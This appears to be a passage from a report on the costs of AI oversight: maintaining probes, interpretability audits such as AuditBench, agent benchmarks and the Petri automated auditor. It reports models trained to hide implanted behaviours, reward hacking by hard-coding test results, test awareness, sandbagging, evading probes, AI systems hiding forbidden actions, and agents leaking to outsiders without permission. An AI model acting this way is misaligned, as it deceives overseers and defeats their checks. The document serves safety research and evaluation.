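Duan's rates can replace the invented 40% in the earlier worked example, where the monitor cost $200,000 to build, a recheck cost $5,000 and a repair cost $50,000. After a compression, the expected upkeep is $5,000 + 0.019 × $50,000, or about $6,000. After LoRA fine-tuning, it is $5,000 + 0.433 × $50,000, or about $26,700.

The last two rows of the table vary the cost of a repair. If the developer still has the labelled texts, retraining might cost $2,000, mostly for an engineer's time. If the texts are lost and realignment fails, the developer may have to spend the whole $200,000 again.

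| Update | Cost of a repair | Upkeep per update | Break-even cases per release, six releases | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | $50,000 | $6,000 | 19,200 | 3,000 |
| LoRA | $50,000 | $26,700 | 27,900 | 13,400 |
| QLoRA | $50,000 | $31,900 | 30,100 | 16,000 |
| LoRA, labelled texts kept | $2,000 | $5,900 | 19,200 | 2,900 |
| LoRA, labelled texts lost | $200,000 | $91,700 | 55,100 | 46,100 |

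If each repair costs $50,000, the most fragile monitor costs several times as much to maintain as the sturdiest. The most fragile is a probe for personal information. Its performance drops sharply in at least 82% of fine-tunings, and it needs about $46,000 of upkeep per fine-tuning. The sturdiest, a probe that tells dangerous requests from harmless ones, needs at most $11,000.

With an update every 57 days, upkeep at $26,700 per update costs about $170,000 a year, and after 14 months the developer has spent as much on upkeep as on building the monitor. At $5,900 per update, upkeep costs about $38,000 a year.

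Upkeep also affects the choice between a probe and a text classifier. Suppose both need the $5,000 recheck, and the text classifier never needs repairs but costs $0.0006 more per prompt. If an average update adds $21,700 in repairs to the probe, the probe is cheaper only above about 36 million prompts per release. If the developer kept the labelled texts and repairs add only $870, the threshold falls to about 1.4 million. A small service that updates often should prefer the text classifier, unless it can retrain its probes very cheaply.

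### Labelled data as the lasting asset

Most of a probe's value is in the labelled examples used to train it. The weights fit only one model, but they take minutes to recompute, and developers can reuse the same examples to train new weights for every later model. In the table above, keeping the examples saves about $86,000 per fine-tuning compared with rebuilding the monitor.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) put probes through an unusually severe test by training models specifically to lower a probe's score. A fixed probe soon stopped being useful, because the model learned to lower the score while still behaving badly. A probe that was repeatedly refitted on the same labelled examples (750 harmful and 750 harmless in the main experiment) kept working, and the model's behaviour improved. At the end of training, a fresh probe was about as accurate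 as one on the original model. Ordinary updates don't train the model to lower the probe's score, so the labelled examples should hold up at least as well under them.

But labelled data can go out of date too. A label such as "this prompt asks for help with a cyberattack" stays true whichever model receives the prompt, but the developer has to collect labels such as "the model gave in to the user" again after an update, because they describe one model's behaviour. Any old collection will also lack new kinds of attack. Saved activations go out of date fastest, since after an update they are useful only for realigning the old model's activations with the new model's.

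A company that buys a monitor from a supplier should therefore ask for the labelled texts and the harmless calibration prompts along with the weights. Without them, it can realign the probe after an update but can't reliably check whether the repair worked.

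## Interpretability tools in an audit

Building a probe requires somebody to choose a property in advance and collect labelled examples of it. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour has no such examples because they don't yet know what the behaviour is. Interpretability tools may help by turning a model's activations into something a person or an AI agent can read. But an auditor can also ask the model many varied questions, which costs very little, so an expensive tool is worthwhile only if it finds failures that questioning misses.

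### What each tool needs

Steering vectors take the least work of these tools. A researcher runs pairs of texts through the model, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and subtracts the dishonest answer's activations from the honest one's. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it writes should push it towards honesty. A handful of pairs is enough, so recomputing the vector for a new model takes almost no work.

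A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs far more. It is a network that rewrites the activations for a token, a list x of n numbers, as a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to recover x from f:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of f above zero. Each entry of f is called a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable subject, such as government regulation. In Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B, n is 1,152, and the SAEs built for it have between 16,000 and a million features. After training, someone has to work out what each feature responds to.

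An activation oracle is an LLM trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. Anthropic has built a related tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The tool consists of two copies of the model under study, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other trained to reconstruct the activation from the description. The developer therefore has to train two more models as large as the original.

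### The price of an open suite

Google has published some figures on the computing and storage it used to build its open SAE suites. For the first Gemma Scope, built for the Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers five sizes of Gemma 3, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much data costs $2.2 million a month.

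The volume is large because the suite covers many locations in each model. At two bytes a number, the activations of Gemma 3 1B at a single location take up 2.3 kilobytes per token, or 2.3 terabytes for a billion tokens. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three locations in every layer, with two widths and two levels of sparsity at each location. They write that such a suite remains costly compared with steering vectors or probes.

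Neither release gives the cost of labelling its features. McDougall and colleagues had an LLM write an explanation of a feature from example texts, then tested whether a model could use the explanation to predict which other texts would activate it. If that costs a cent per feature, labelling one SAE with 256,000 features costs about $2,600. Paying people $5 per feature would cost $1.3 million. The standard SAEs for one layer contain about 1.6 million features in total. Labelling them for every layer of a 60-layer model would cost about $1 million even with an LLM, but an auditor rarely needs more than a few layers.

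### The AuditBench experiment

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to find out which tools help an auditor. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, are easy to notice, but others appear only in certain situations. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

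The team trained four models for each behaviour, two on 3,000 example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. Many of these models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the team then trained them to conceal it, using transcripts with the confessions removed. For half of the models, this training also penalised the original confessions.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if an LLM judge matched any of them to the true one. The team compared 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs per model and 11,648 runs in total. In every configuration, the agent could also talk to the model normally.

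| What the agent had besides conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Varied batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied batches in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Varied batches in which the model's answer has a fixed opening | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

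In the three best configurations, a second LLM writes 20 or 100 different prompts, runs them all and passes the answers to the agent. These tools don't read activations, and they use very little compute. A batch of 100 answers contains at most 12,800 tokens.

The table shows corrected figures. In their March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% for conversation alone. They later found a fault in the data for the stricter secrecy training, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

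The five tools that use the model's internals were two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words the model is about to predict. They helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same secrecy training, it stayed at about 34%. With the stricter secrecy training, the internal tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than conversation alone.

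The best prompting tool's success rate also depended heavily on the training method. It found 86.6% of behaviours in the easiest group and 82.6% in document-trained models with stricter secrecy training. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. A model that has learned a behaviour from documents may repeat those documents when asked to continue a text.

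Internal tools made a large difference in a few cases. One model argues against AI regulation, but only when specific laws come up. In the easiest version of this model, conversation alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, SAEs in 8 and activation oracles in 14. (The March post reported 88% for the oracles against 0%.) But two of the batch prompting tools found it in 15 runs.

### From evidence to a finding

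Several tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure the evidence separately, they had an LLM that knew the true behaviour judge whether a tool's output pointed to it. This is easier than guessing the behaviour from the same output.

One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

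Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Sometimes the agent ignored a tool altogether, as in two thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model continue raw text. The batch version solved this by making the varied attempts automatically, which is probably why it did much better than the same method run one prompt at a time.

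Making an internal tool's output readable adds to the work of building it. The SAE tool collects the 50 strongest features for each token in 50 prompts, which makes 100,000 entries if each prompt has 40 tokens. The team had an LLM discard features about grammar, as well as token positions whose features had no common theme, and tested 11 settings of this filter on 12 models to find the best one. The team didn't have to build the SAE itself, because the company Goodfire had already published one for Llama with an explanation of each feature.

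A better agent might need less help. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than Anthropic's best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. They released their models and agent, so testing a new tool on all 56 models takes 896 more runs. Human teams are harder to reuse. In an earlier exercise, three of four found a hidden objective, but a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

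### Extra failures found per dollar

An audit tool should be judged by how many more failures it finds for the money than the best cheap alternative would. Suppose a developer audits M models that each have a hidden failure. A tool finds it with probability p_tool, and the alternative with probability p_alt. With build cost F and running costs c per audit, the number of extra failures found per dollar is

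M(p_tool − p_alt) / [F + M(c_tool − c_alt)]

If a model cost $2 million to train, SAEs on the scale of the first Gemma Scope would cost 15% of that, or $300,000. Suppose they raise the audit success rate from 40.2% with conversation to 46.9%, as the internal tools did on average for the easiest models, and ignore running costs. Auditors would then find 67 more failures over 1,000 audits, at about $4,500 each, but only 1.3 more over 20 audits, at about $224,000 each. Even $224,000 would be cheap if each failure could cause $10 million of damage.

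However, the same tool finds 397 fewer failures per 1,000 audits than batch prompting, which finds 464 more than conversation alone. If batch prompting adds $1 to the cost of each audit, each extra failure it finds costs about $2.

The case for SAEs is much stronger for the model that argues against AI regulation. A developer can repeat an audit until it has a 95% chance of finding the behaviour, but somebody then has to test the ten guesses from each run, because in a real audit no judge knows the answer. The table assumes that each run costs $1 and testing each guess costs $5.

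| Method | Success per run | Runs for a 95% chance | Guesses to test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 1 in 16 | 47 | 470 | $2,397 |
| SAEs | 8 in 16 | 5 | 50 | $255 |
| Activation oracles | 14 in 16 | 2 | 20 | $102 |
| Batch prompting (two of the three tools) | 15 in 16 | 2 | 20 | $102 |

Here SAEs save $2,142 per audit over conversation alone and recover their fixed cost of $300,000 after about 140 audits. They never recover it against batch prompting, because each audit costs $153 more with SAEs even when the fixed cost is excluded. The first row is very uncertain, since one success in 16 is compatible with a true rate of 30%, and nine runs would be enough at that rate. Many of the guesses would also be duplicates.

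An auditor could use SAEs and batch prompting together, but AuditBench gave the agent only one extra tool at a time, so its results don't show how much SAEs would add to batch prompting. On the easiest models, batch prompting missed 13.4% of behaviours. If internal tools caught 46.9% of those too, they would add about 6 points, but they would add nothing if both methods fail on the same models. The hardest models leave more room for improvement because the average success rate on them was 22.2%, but no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points on those models.

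### Whether real audits are different

A behaviour that researchers have implanted may be easier to find by prompting than one that emerges by accident. The success of raw text completion on models trained on documents describing the behaviour supports this, because few real failures will come from such documents. But implanted behaviours may also be easier to find with internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning causes interpretable changes in a small part of a model's activations. Behaviour that arises from ordinary training may be more diffuse, so it isn't clear whether the benchmark favours prompting or internal tools.

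Prompting could also stop working if models learn to behave well whenever someone questions them. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor who reads only the answers would miss this. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise in which the models' answers alone weren't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

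This is the best reason to pay for internal tools, although AuditBench offers it little support. When the team trained models more heavily not to confess, the internal tools lost their advantage on the document-trained models. However, learning not to confess is different from recognising a test and acting normally until it is over.

Newer tools may also do better than those in AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents equipped with their autoencoders outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The result is encouraging but comes from a test on one model, and a fair cost comparison would have to include training two copies of the target.

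Reuse is a stronger argument for SAEs than their results in a single audit. Goodfire's SAE served all 56 models in AuditBench. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used the existing Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to identify which features fine-tuning had disturbed in versions of Gemma 3 1B trained for four tasks. If 100 groups use a $300,000 suite, it costs $3,000 per group. For a closed model, only the developer can build the suite, and few people outside the company will be able to use it.

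### How long the features last

Whether old SAEs still work after fine-tuning depends on what the auditor uses them for. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs reconstructed activations only about 7% to 8% worse than on the base models, and most of that loss came from switching to chat text rather than from changes in the model.

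But the chat models often used different features from their base models. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most. On those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. For Gemma 2 2B, they also listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists.

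The features on the chat model's list influenced its refusals. When the team combined them into a single direction and removed it from the activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction made from the base model's list reduced it only to about 70%. An auditor who monitors refusal with the base model's list would therefore be looking mostly at the wrong features, even though the SAE still works. Compiling a new list requires only a set of harmful and harmless prompts.

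After larger changes to a model, the SAE needs repair as well. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models from two families through five generations, each trained on text written by the previous one. The original SAEs fitted each later generation worse. Fine-tuning an SAE restored most of its reconstruction accuracy, but in one family its few most relevant features remained less useful for identifying concepts. A developer who checks only reconstruction could therefore mistake a partial repair for a complete one, just as a developer who checks only a probe's AUROC can miss a shifted threshold.

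Galichin and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the chat models with a quarter as much text as the originals, and the new ones did better. If an update costs a quarter of the original $300,000, or $75,000, then upkeep at one release every 57 days, the recent pace for Claude Opus, would cost about $480,000 a year, more than the original build. McDougall and colleagues started their chat-model SAEs from the base-model ones instead of training from scratch. Google, though, trained a whole new suite when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

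### Where the labs now put their effort

Google DeepMind had begun to change its approach before it released that suite. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would instead work directly on safety problems where it had a comparative advantage, and measure its progress with experiments. Soon afterwards, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the team, cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as an influence.

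The team released Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after the announcement. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now more excited about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour than about inventing new kinds of SAE. Their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple alternatives. AuditBench later made this comparison for audits.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of bad behaviour.

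One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Prompting is a weaker alternative to interpretability tools here than in AuditBench, because the investigators already know what the model did, and asking it why may produce a false explanation.

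The cost of internal tools could also fall sharply. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most individual neurons in today's models are understandable as they are, so researchers don't need to train a second network to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, auditors could skip the most expensive step in building SAEs, and a developer that pays for a new suite now may use it only briefly.

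## Tests rerun on every new model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Like the batch prompting tools in AuditBench, it works on any model. But the old scores describe the old model, so the developer has to run the tasks again for every release. If a benchmark has T tasks, the developer attempts each one R times and an attempt costs c, testing K releases costs

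F + K·T·R·c

Each release adds a cost of T·R·c. This is small for short questions but can reach thousands of dollars for agents, which may take dozens of steps on a task.

### What a round of testing costs

For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They made 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Setting up a single benchmark used to take up to a person-week, and running it could take weeks. Their software, which anyone can use, cut both to hours, but it doesn't reduce what the models cost.

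At these prices, testing one model on all nine benchmarks costs about $4,400. A developer that releases a model every 57 days, the recent pace for Claude Opus, would pay about $28,000 a year.

That pays for one attempt per task, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an overview published on Hugging Face, cites a customer-service benchmark where success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight attempts. Repeating every run eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000 and the developer's yearly bill to about $230,000.

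Whether repeats are worth the money depends on the question. The variance of an average score is roughly

V_task/T + V_run/(T·R)

where V_task measures how much success rates differ between tasks and V_run measures the luck of a single run. Repeats shrink only the second term, while new tasks shrink both, so new tasks are the better buy for a more exact average. Repeats are necessary for finding out how reliably an agent does one particular thing, and eight are few for that purpose. If an agent passes a safety test eight times out of eight, its true failure rate on that test could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

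Teams rerun tests much more often during development than for releases. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent at Meta, using records of 574 runs of a 519-question test over 52 days, or about 11 a day. Each run takes about three hours.

### Why costs differ so much

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected costs from the leaderboard after it had grown. In the table, a pass is one agent attempting every task once.

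| Benchmark | Tasks | Median pass | Most expensive pass | Range per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.02 to $5.37 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $0.08 to $32.00 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.05 to $17.14 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | Under $0.01 to $9.62 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (repeating published research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $0.05 to $11.33 |
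| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 | Under $0.01 to $0.90 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.01 to $3.61 |

Much of the spread within each row comes from model prices. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of the Online Mind2Web benchmark because they expected a single pass to cost about $20,000.

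The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, also affects the cost of testing. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% and cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% and cost $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this ninefold cost gap to the scaffolds, but the agents also used different models, so it isn't clear how much of it the scaffold caused.

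Token use depends on how many steps the agent may take, and it rises faster than the number of steps. Before each step, an agent usually rereads everything that has happened so far. If each step adds m tokens, an agent that takes n steps reads

m·n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total, so twice as many steps means about four times as much reading. Discounts for text the provider has recently processed soften this.

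Extra spending often bought nothing. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

Newer benchmarks can cost far more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs of $64 to $2,270 a pass, depending on the model and which of five benchmarks is used. *Beyond Outcomes* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass of Claude Opus 4.8 through APEX-Agents, a set of 480 long professional tasks, costs about $10,900. That is about $23 a run, more than 12 times the average on the 2025 leaderboard.

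### How much shorter a test can be

Developers of question-and-answer tests found a way to cut costs. In 2022, running Stanford's HELM benchmark on 30 models cost roughly $100,000. Researchers later found that they could rank the models nearly the same way with a hundredth, or even a two-hundredth, of the computing. Another group cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

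Such large cuts are possible because the error in the score depends mainly on how many questions remain, not on their share of the original test. If a model gets half of the questions right, its score on 100 random questions would be off by about four percentage points on average. Choosing questions that each represent many similar ones reduces the error further.

Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks than short-answer benchmarks, so there is less room to shrink them. A 50-task benchmark, for example, can't be cut a hundredfold. Chance also affects an agent's run more than it affects a short answer, and the results depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

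Ndzomga therefore tried a modest cut, keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A task that almost every agent solves gives little information because it rarely separates two agents. At p = 0.95, p(1 − p) is only about 0.05, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, shrinking a benchmark by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, which the overview on Hugging Face rounds to 2 to 3.5.

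The short versions ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full versions, with an average correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. They were less reliable for predicting full scores. For agents with a scaffold that was missing from the earlier data, the best selection methods explained 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% when the earlier data could include the same scaffold.

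The filter also has a build cost. Ndzomga estimates that it needs results from five to ten full passes. A developer that pays for m passes only to choose the tasks, and then saves a share s of every later pass by using the short version, breaks even after m/s passes, whatever a pass costs. At the median saving of 58%, that is 9 to 17 models. With a release every 57 days, breaking even would take 17 months or longer, and a large jump in ability can make the selection useless before then. Public leaderboards remove this cost when they publish results for each task.

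Newer methods shrink tests by much more than 3.5-fold, but with larger errors. Guo and colleagues used 20 tasks in place of the 480 in APEX-Agents, a 24-fold cut, and 20 in place of the 800 in a test of tool use, a 40-fold cut. Their method predicts an agent's score from whether it succeeds and how it works, such as how often its tool calls fail. The predicted scores were off by about four points on average, and the method put about nine out of ten pairs of agents in the right order. The APEX-Agents result rests on only about five test models at a time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), the smallest subsets that reliably kept the ranking of computer-use agents were between 1.2 and 5.9 times shorter than the original tests.

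A developer can also save money within each run. Shi and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from an agent's first steps whether it would succeed, and stopped the run once confidence in the prediction was high enough. Stopping early saved 13% to 26% of steps and changed success rates by one or two percentage points on average. A 26% saving on a benchmark half as long would cut the cost to about 37% of the original.

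All these methods are designed to preserve average scores or rankings, which can make them dangerous for safety tests. If 49 of 50 models refuse to help with a cyberattack, the task has a 98% pass rate, so Ndzomga's filter would remove it, even though it identified the one model that didn't refuse. Stopping a run early also hides anything harmful the agent would have done later.

Drawing tasks from several benchmarks can improve the reliability of a model ranking more than adding tasks to one benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed about 30,000 runs and measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences between models would persist under new conditions. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding any number of similar tasks to a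 single benchmark would have raised it by less than 0.1.

### Why testing needs larger budgets

These methods lower the cost of a test, but evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that many agent tests already allow too little compute. A test normally limits how many tokens an agent can use on a task, and an agent that reaches the limit fails. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models five times on each task in seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, these limits were 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones.

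A higher token limit helped the newest models most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares models' time horizons on hacking tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One simulated attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that tested only at the lower limit could wrongly conclude that its model couldn't carry out such attacks.

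AISI's hacking set has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each make 355 runs. At $3 per million tokens, those runs would cost at most about $2,700 with the lower limit and $53,000 with the higher one. Actual bills would be smaller because successful runs stop early and providers often charge less for text the model rereads. A developer can also save money by skipping separate tests at low limits, since a long run already shows what the agent had achieved after 2.5 million tokens.

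Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

But the recurring cost will probably grow as agents improve. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises almost in proportion to the time it would take a person, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. At $3 per million tokens, one attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $3,000. Token prices also fall, and OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. But even with a cut that large, a task that needs 20 times as many tokens would cost four times as much.

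### Automated auditors

Benchmarks measure success on tasks built in advance. A developer can look for bad behaviour in a wider range of situations by having an AI model improvise the test. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this, in October 2025.

A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, often in a single paragraph. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and simulates any tools that the model being tested, the target, tries to use. If the target does something unexpected, the auditor can adapt, or go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores each conversation for deception, flattery and other behaviours, so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

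The first release came with 111 scenarios, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. Some models, working as agents in a fictional company, reported wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Anthropic varied the scenario and found that some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Testing a new idea like this takes only minutes of a researcher's time.

However, automated auditors miss things. In 2025 Anthropic tested a similar agent on models with implanted behaviours, and it found 7 of the 10 behaviours. A second agent investigated one model with a hidden goal and identified the goal in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings. Four independent attempts would include a correct answer about as often, but someone would have to recognise it.

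A full audit with the current version takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend", according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. For a rough estimate, suppose each conversation lasts 30 turns, the default maximum, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, half from the auditor and half from the target. By the formula above, the auditor and the target each read 465,000 tokens. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the conversation costs about $3.24. The judge reads it once, which adds about 14 cents.

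In January 2026, Anthropic ran 181 scenarios on each target with two auditors, and three judges scored each of the 362 conversations. Under the same assumptions, that costs about $1,300 per target.

People then have to read the results. A 30,000-token conversation takes about 90 minutes to read, which costs $150 at $100 an hour. Reading all 362 would cost about $54,000, and reading the 36 most worrying ones would cost about $5,400. A researcher who goes straight to the messages the judge cites might need only ten minutes per conversation, which would lower the cost of reading those 36 to $600. However, they would probably notice less of what the judge missed.

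### How scenarios wear out

A scenario becomes less useful once models recognise it as a test and change their behaviour because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro was noticeably more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to mention that it might be in a test.

That release added 70 scenarios to the original 111. To make the conversations more realistic, Anthropic rewrote old scenarios with more concrete details and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor to be rewritten before the target sees them. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test, with a median drop of 47.3%. Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the changes help when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

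Greater realism also changed what some scenarios measured. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that were now less obvious. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that a model behaves better. To compare a new model with old ones, the developer has to rerun the old ones on the new version, at about $1,300 each.

Tests also become less reliable once they are published. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases where agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online, and they had to discard one scaffold because its instructions contained tasks from the test. Petri's scenarios are public, so a future model may have trained on them. A developer can keep some scenarios secret, but then nobody else can use or check them.

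*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that low scores on agent benchmarks often come from faults in the tests' design, such as instructions that don't match what the grader checks. Its own collection contains just 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks, selected through AI audits, human review and repairs.

Anthropic hasn't published what a new scenario costs. Its staff spend most of the development time collecting ideas, then draft scenarios, try them on several models, read the conversations and revise. If this process takes a day per scenario, and each model release makes a tenth of the library useless, replacing scenarios is the largest expense.

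| Cost for each release | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Running the audit | 362 conversations, three judges | $1,300 |
| Reading | 36 conversations, 90 minutes each | $5,400 |
| Renewing the library | 18 scenarios, $800 each | $14,400 |

The total is about $21,000 per release. Cheaper tokens would hardly change it, because 94% of the cost is people's time.

### Sharing and reusing results

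Neural architecture search, the automatic search for good neural network designs, offers an early example of computing results once for everyone to reuse. Comparing two search methods used to mean training many networks. NAS-Bench-101 is a published table of results from a large collection of designs, which took over 100 years of computing time to train on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Without the table, each comparison would have taken between 1 and more than 100 GPU-hours, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. If a TPU-hour is roughly equivalent to a GPU-hour, the table saves as much computing time as it took to build after about 8,800 comparisons at 100 hours each.

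The table stays useful because the designs in it never change. No table covers a new language model, so someone has to pay for its first test. Sharing the results can then save an academic group or an outside auditor the cost of repeating what the developer has already done.

To reuse a test result, other teams need more than the final score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format that records who ran a test, on which model, and with which settings and scoring method, and includes the individual answers where available. According to figures in the Hugging Face overview, which promotes this format, using every agent test result twice saves 50%, while making the test 2 to 3.5 times shorter saves 50% to 71%. For agent tests, this contradicts the overview's claim that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. A developer can do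 both.

Stored results are much less useful once the scaffold changes. In Hardy and colleagues' analysis, rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.93. For rankings of models alone, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. A stored score is therefore good evidence about the system tested, but may be weak evidence about the same model in a different product.

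Reusing old results for a changed agent can be worse than leaving questions out. She and Lin tried assuming that the Meta agent would get the same result again on any question it had almost always passed or almost always failed in the past week. They still had to run 69% of the test, and the score was off by 1.54 points on average. Running a random 67% and ignoring the rest gave an error of 0.93 points. Reuse did worse because old results don't reflect what the update changed.

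Old results are more useful for choosing which questions to ask. Meta now uses fixed subsets of questions that range from easy to hard. With 200 of the 519 questions, the error was 1.4 points, and the error was about the same for five other families of agents whose results were not used to choose the questions. She and Lin still recommend choosing the questions again after major changes and running the full test from time to time.

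Records of how earlier agents worked can also help predict a new agent's score. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, had an LLM summarise stored runs, then predicted the score from how closely the new agent's work resembled that of earlier agents. On a software benchmark, their predictions were off by an average of 8 points after the new agent had done one task, compared with 13 for a method that used only passes and failures. After 20 tasks, the advantage had shrunk to half a point.

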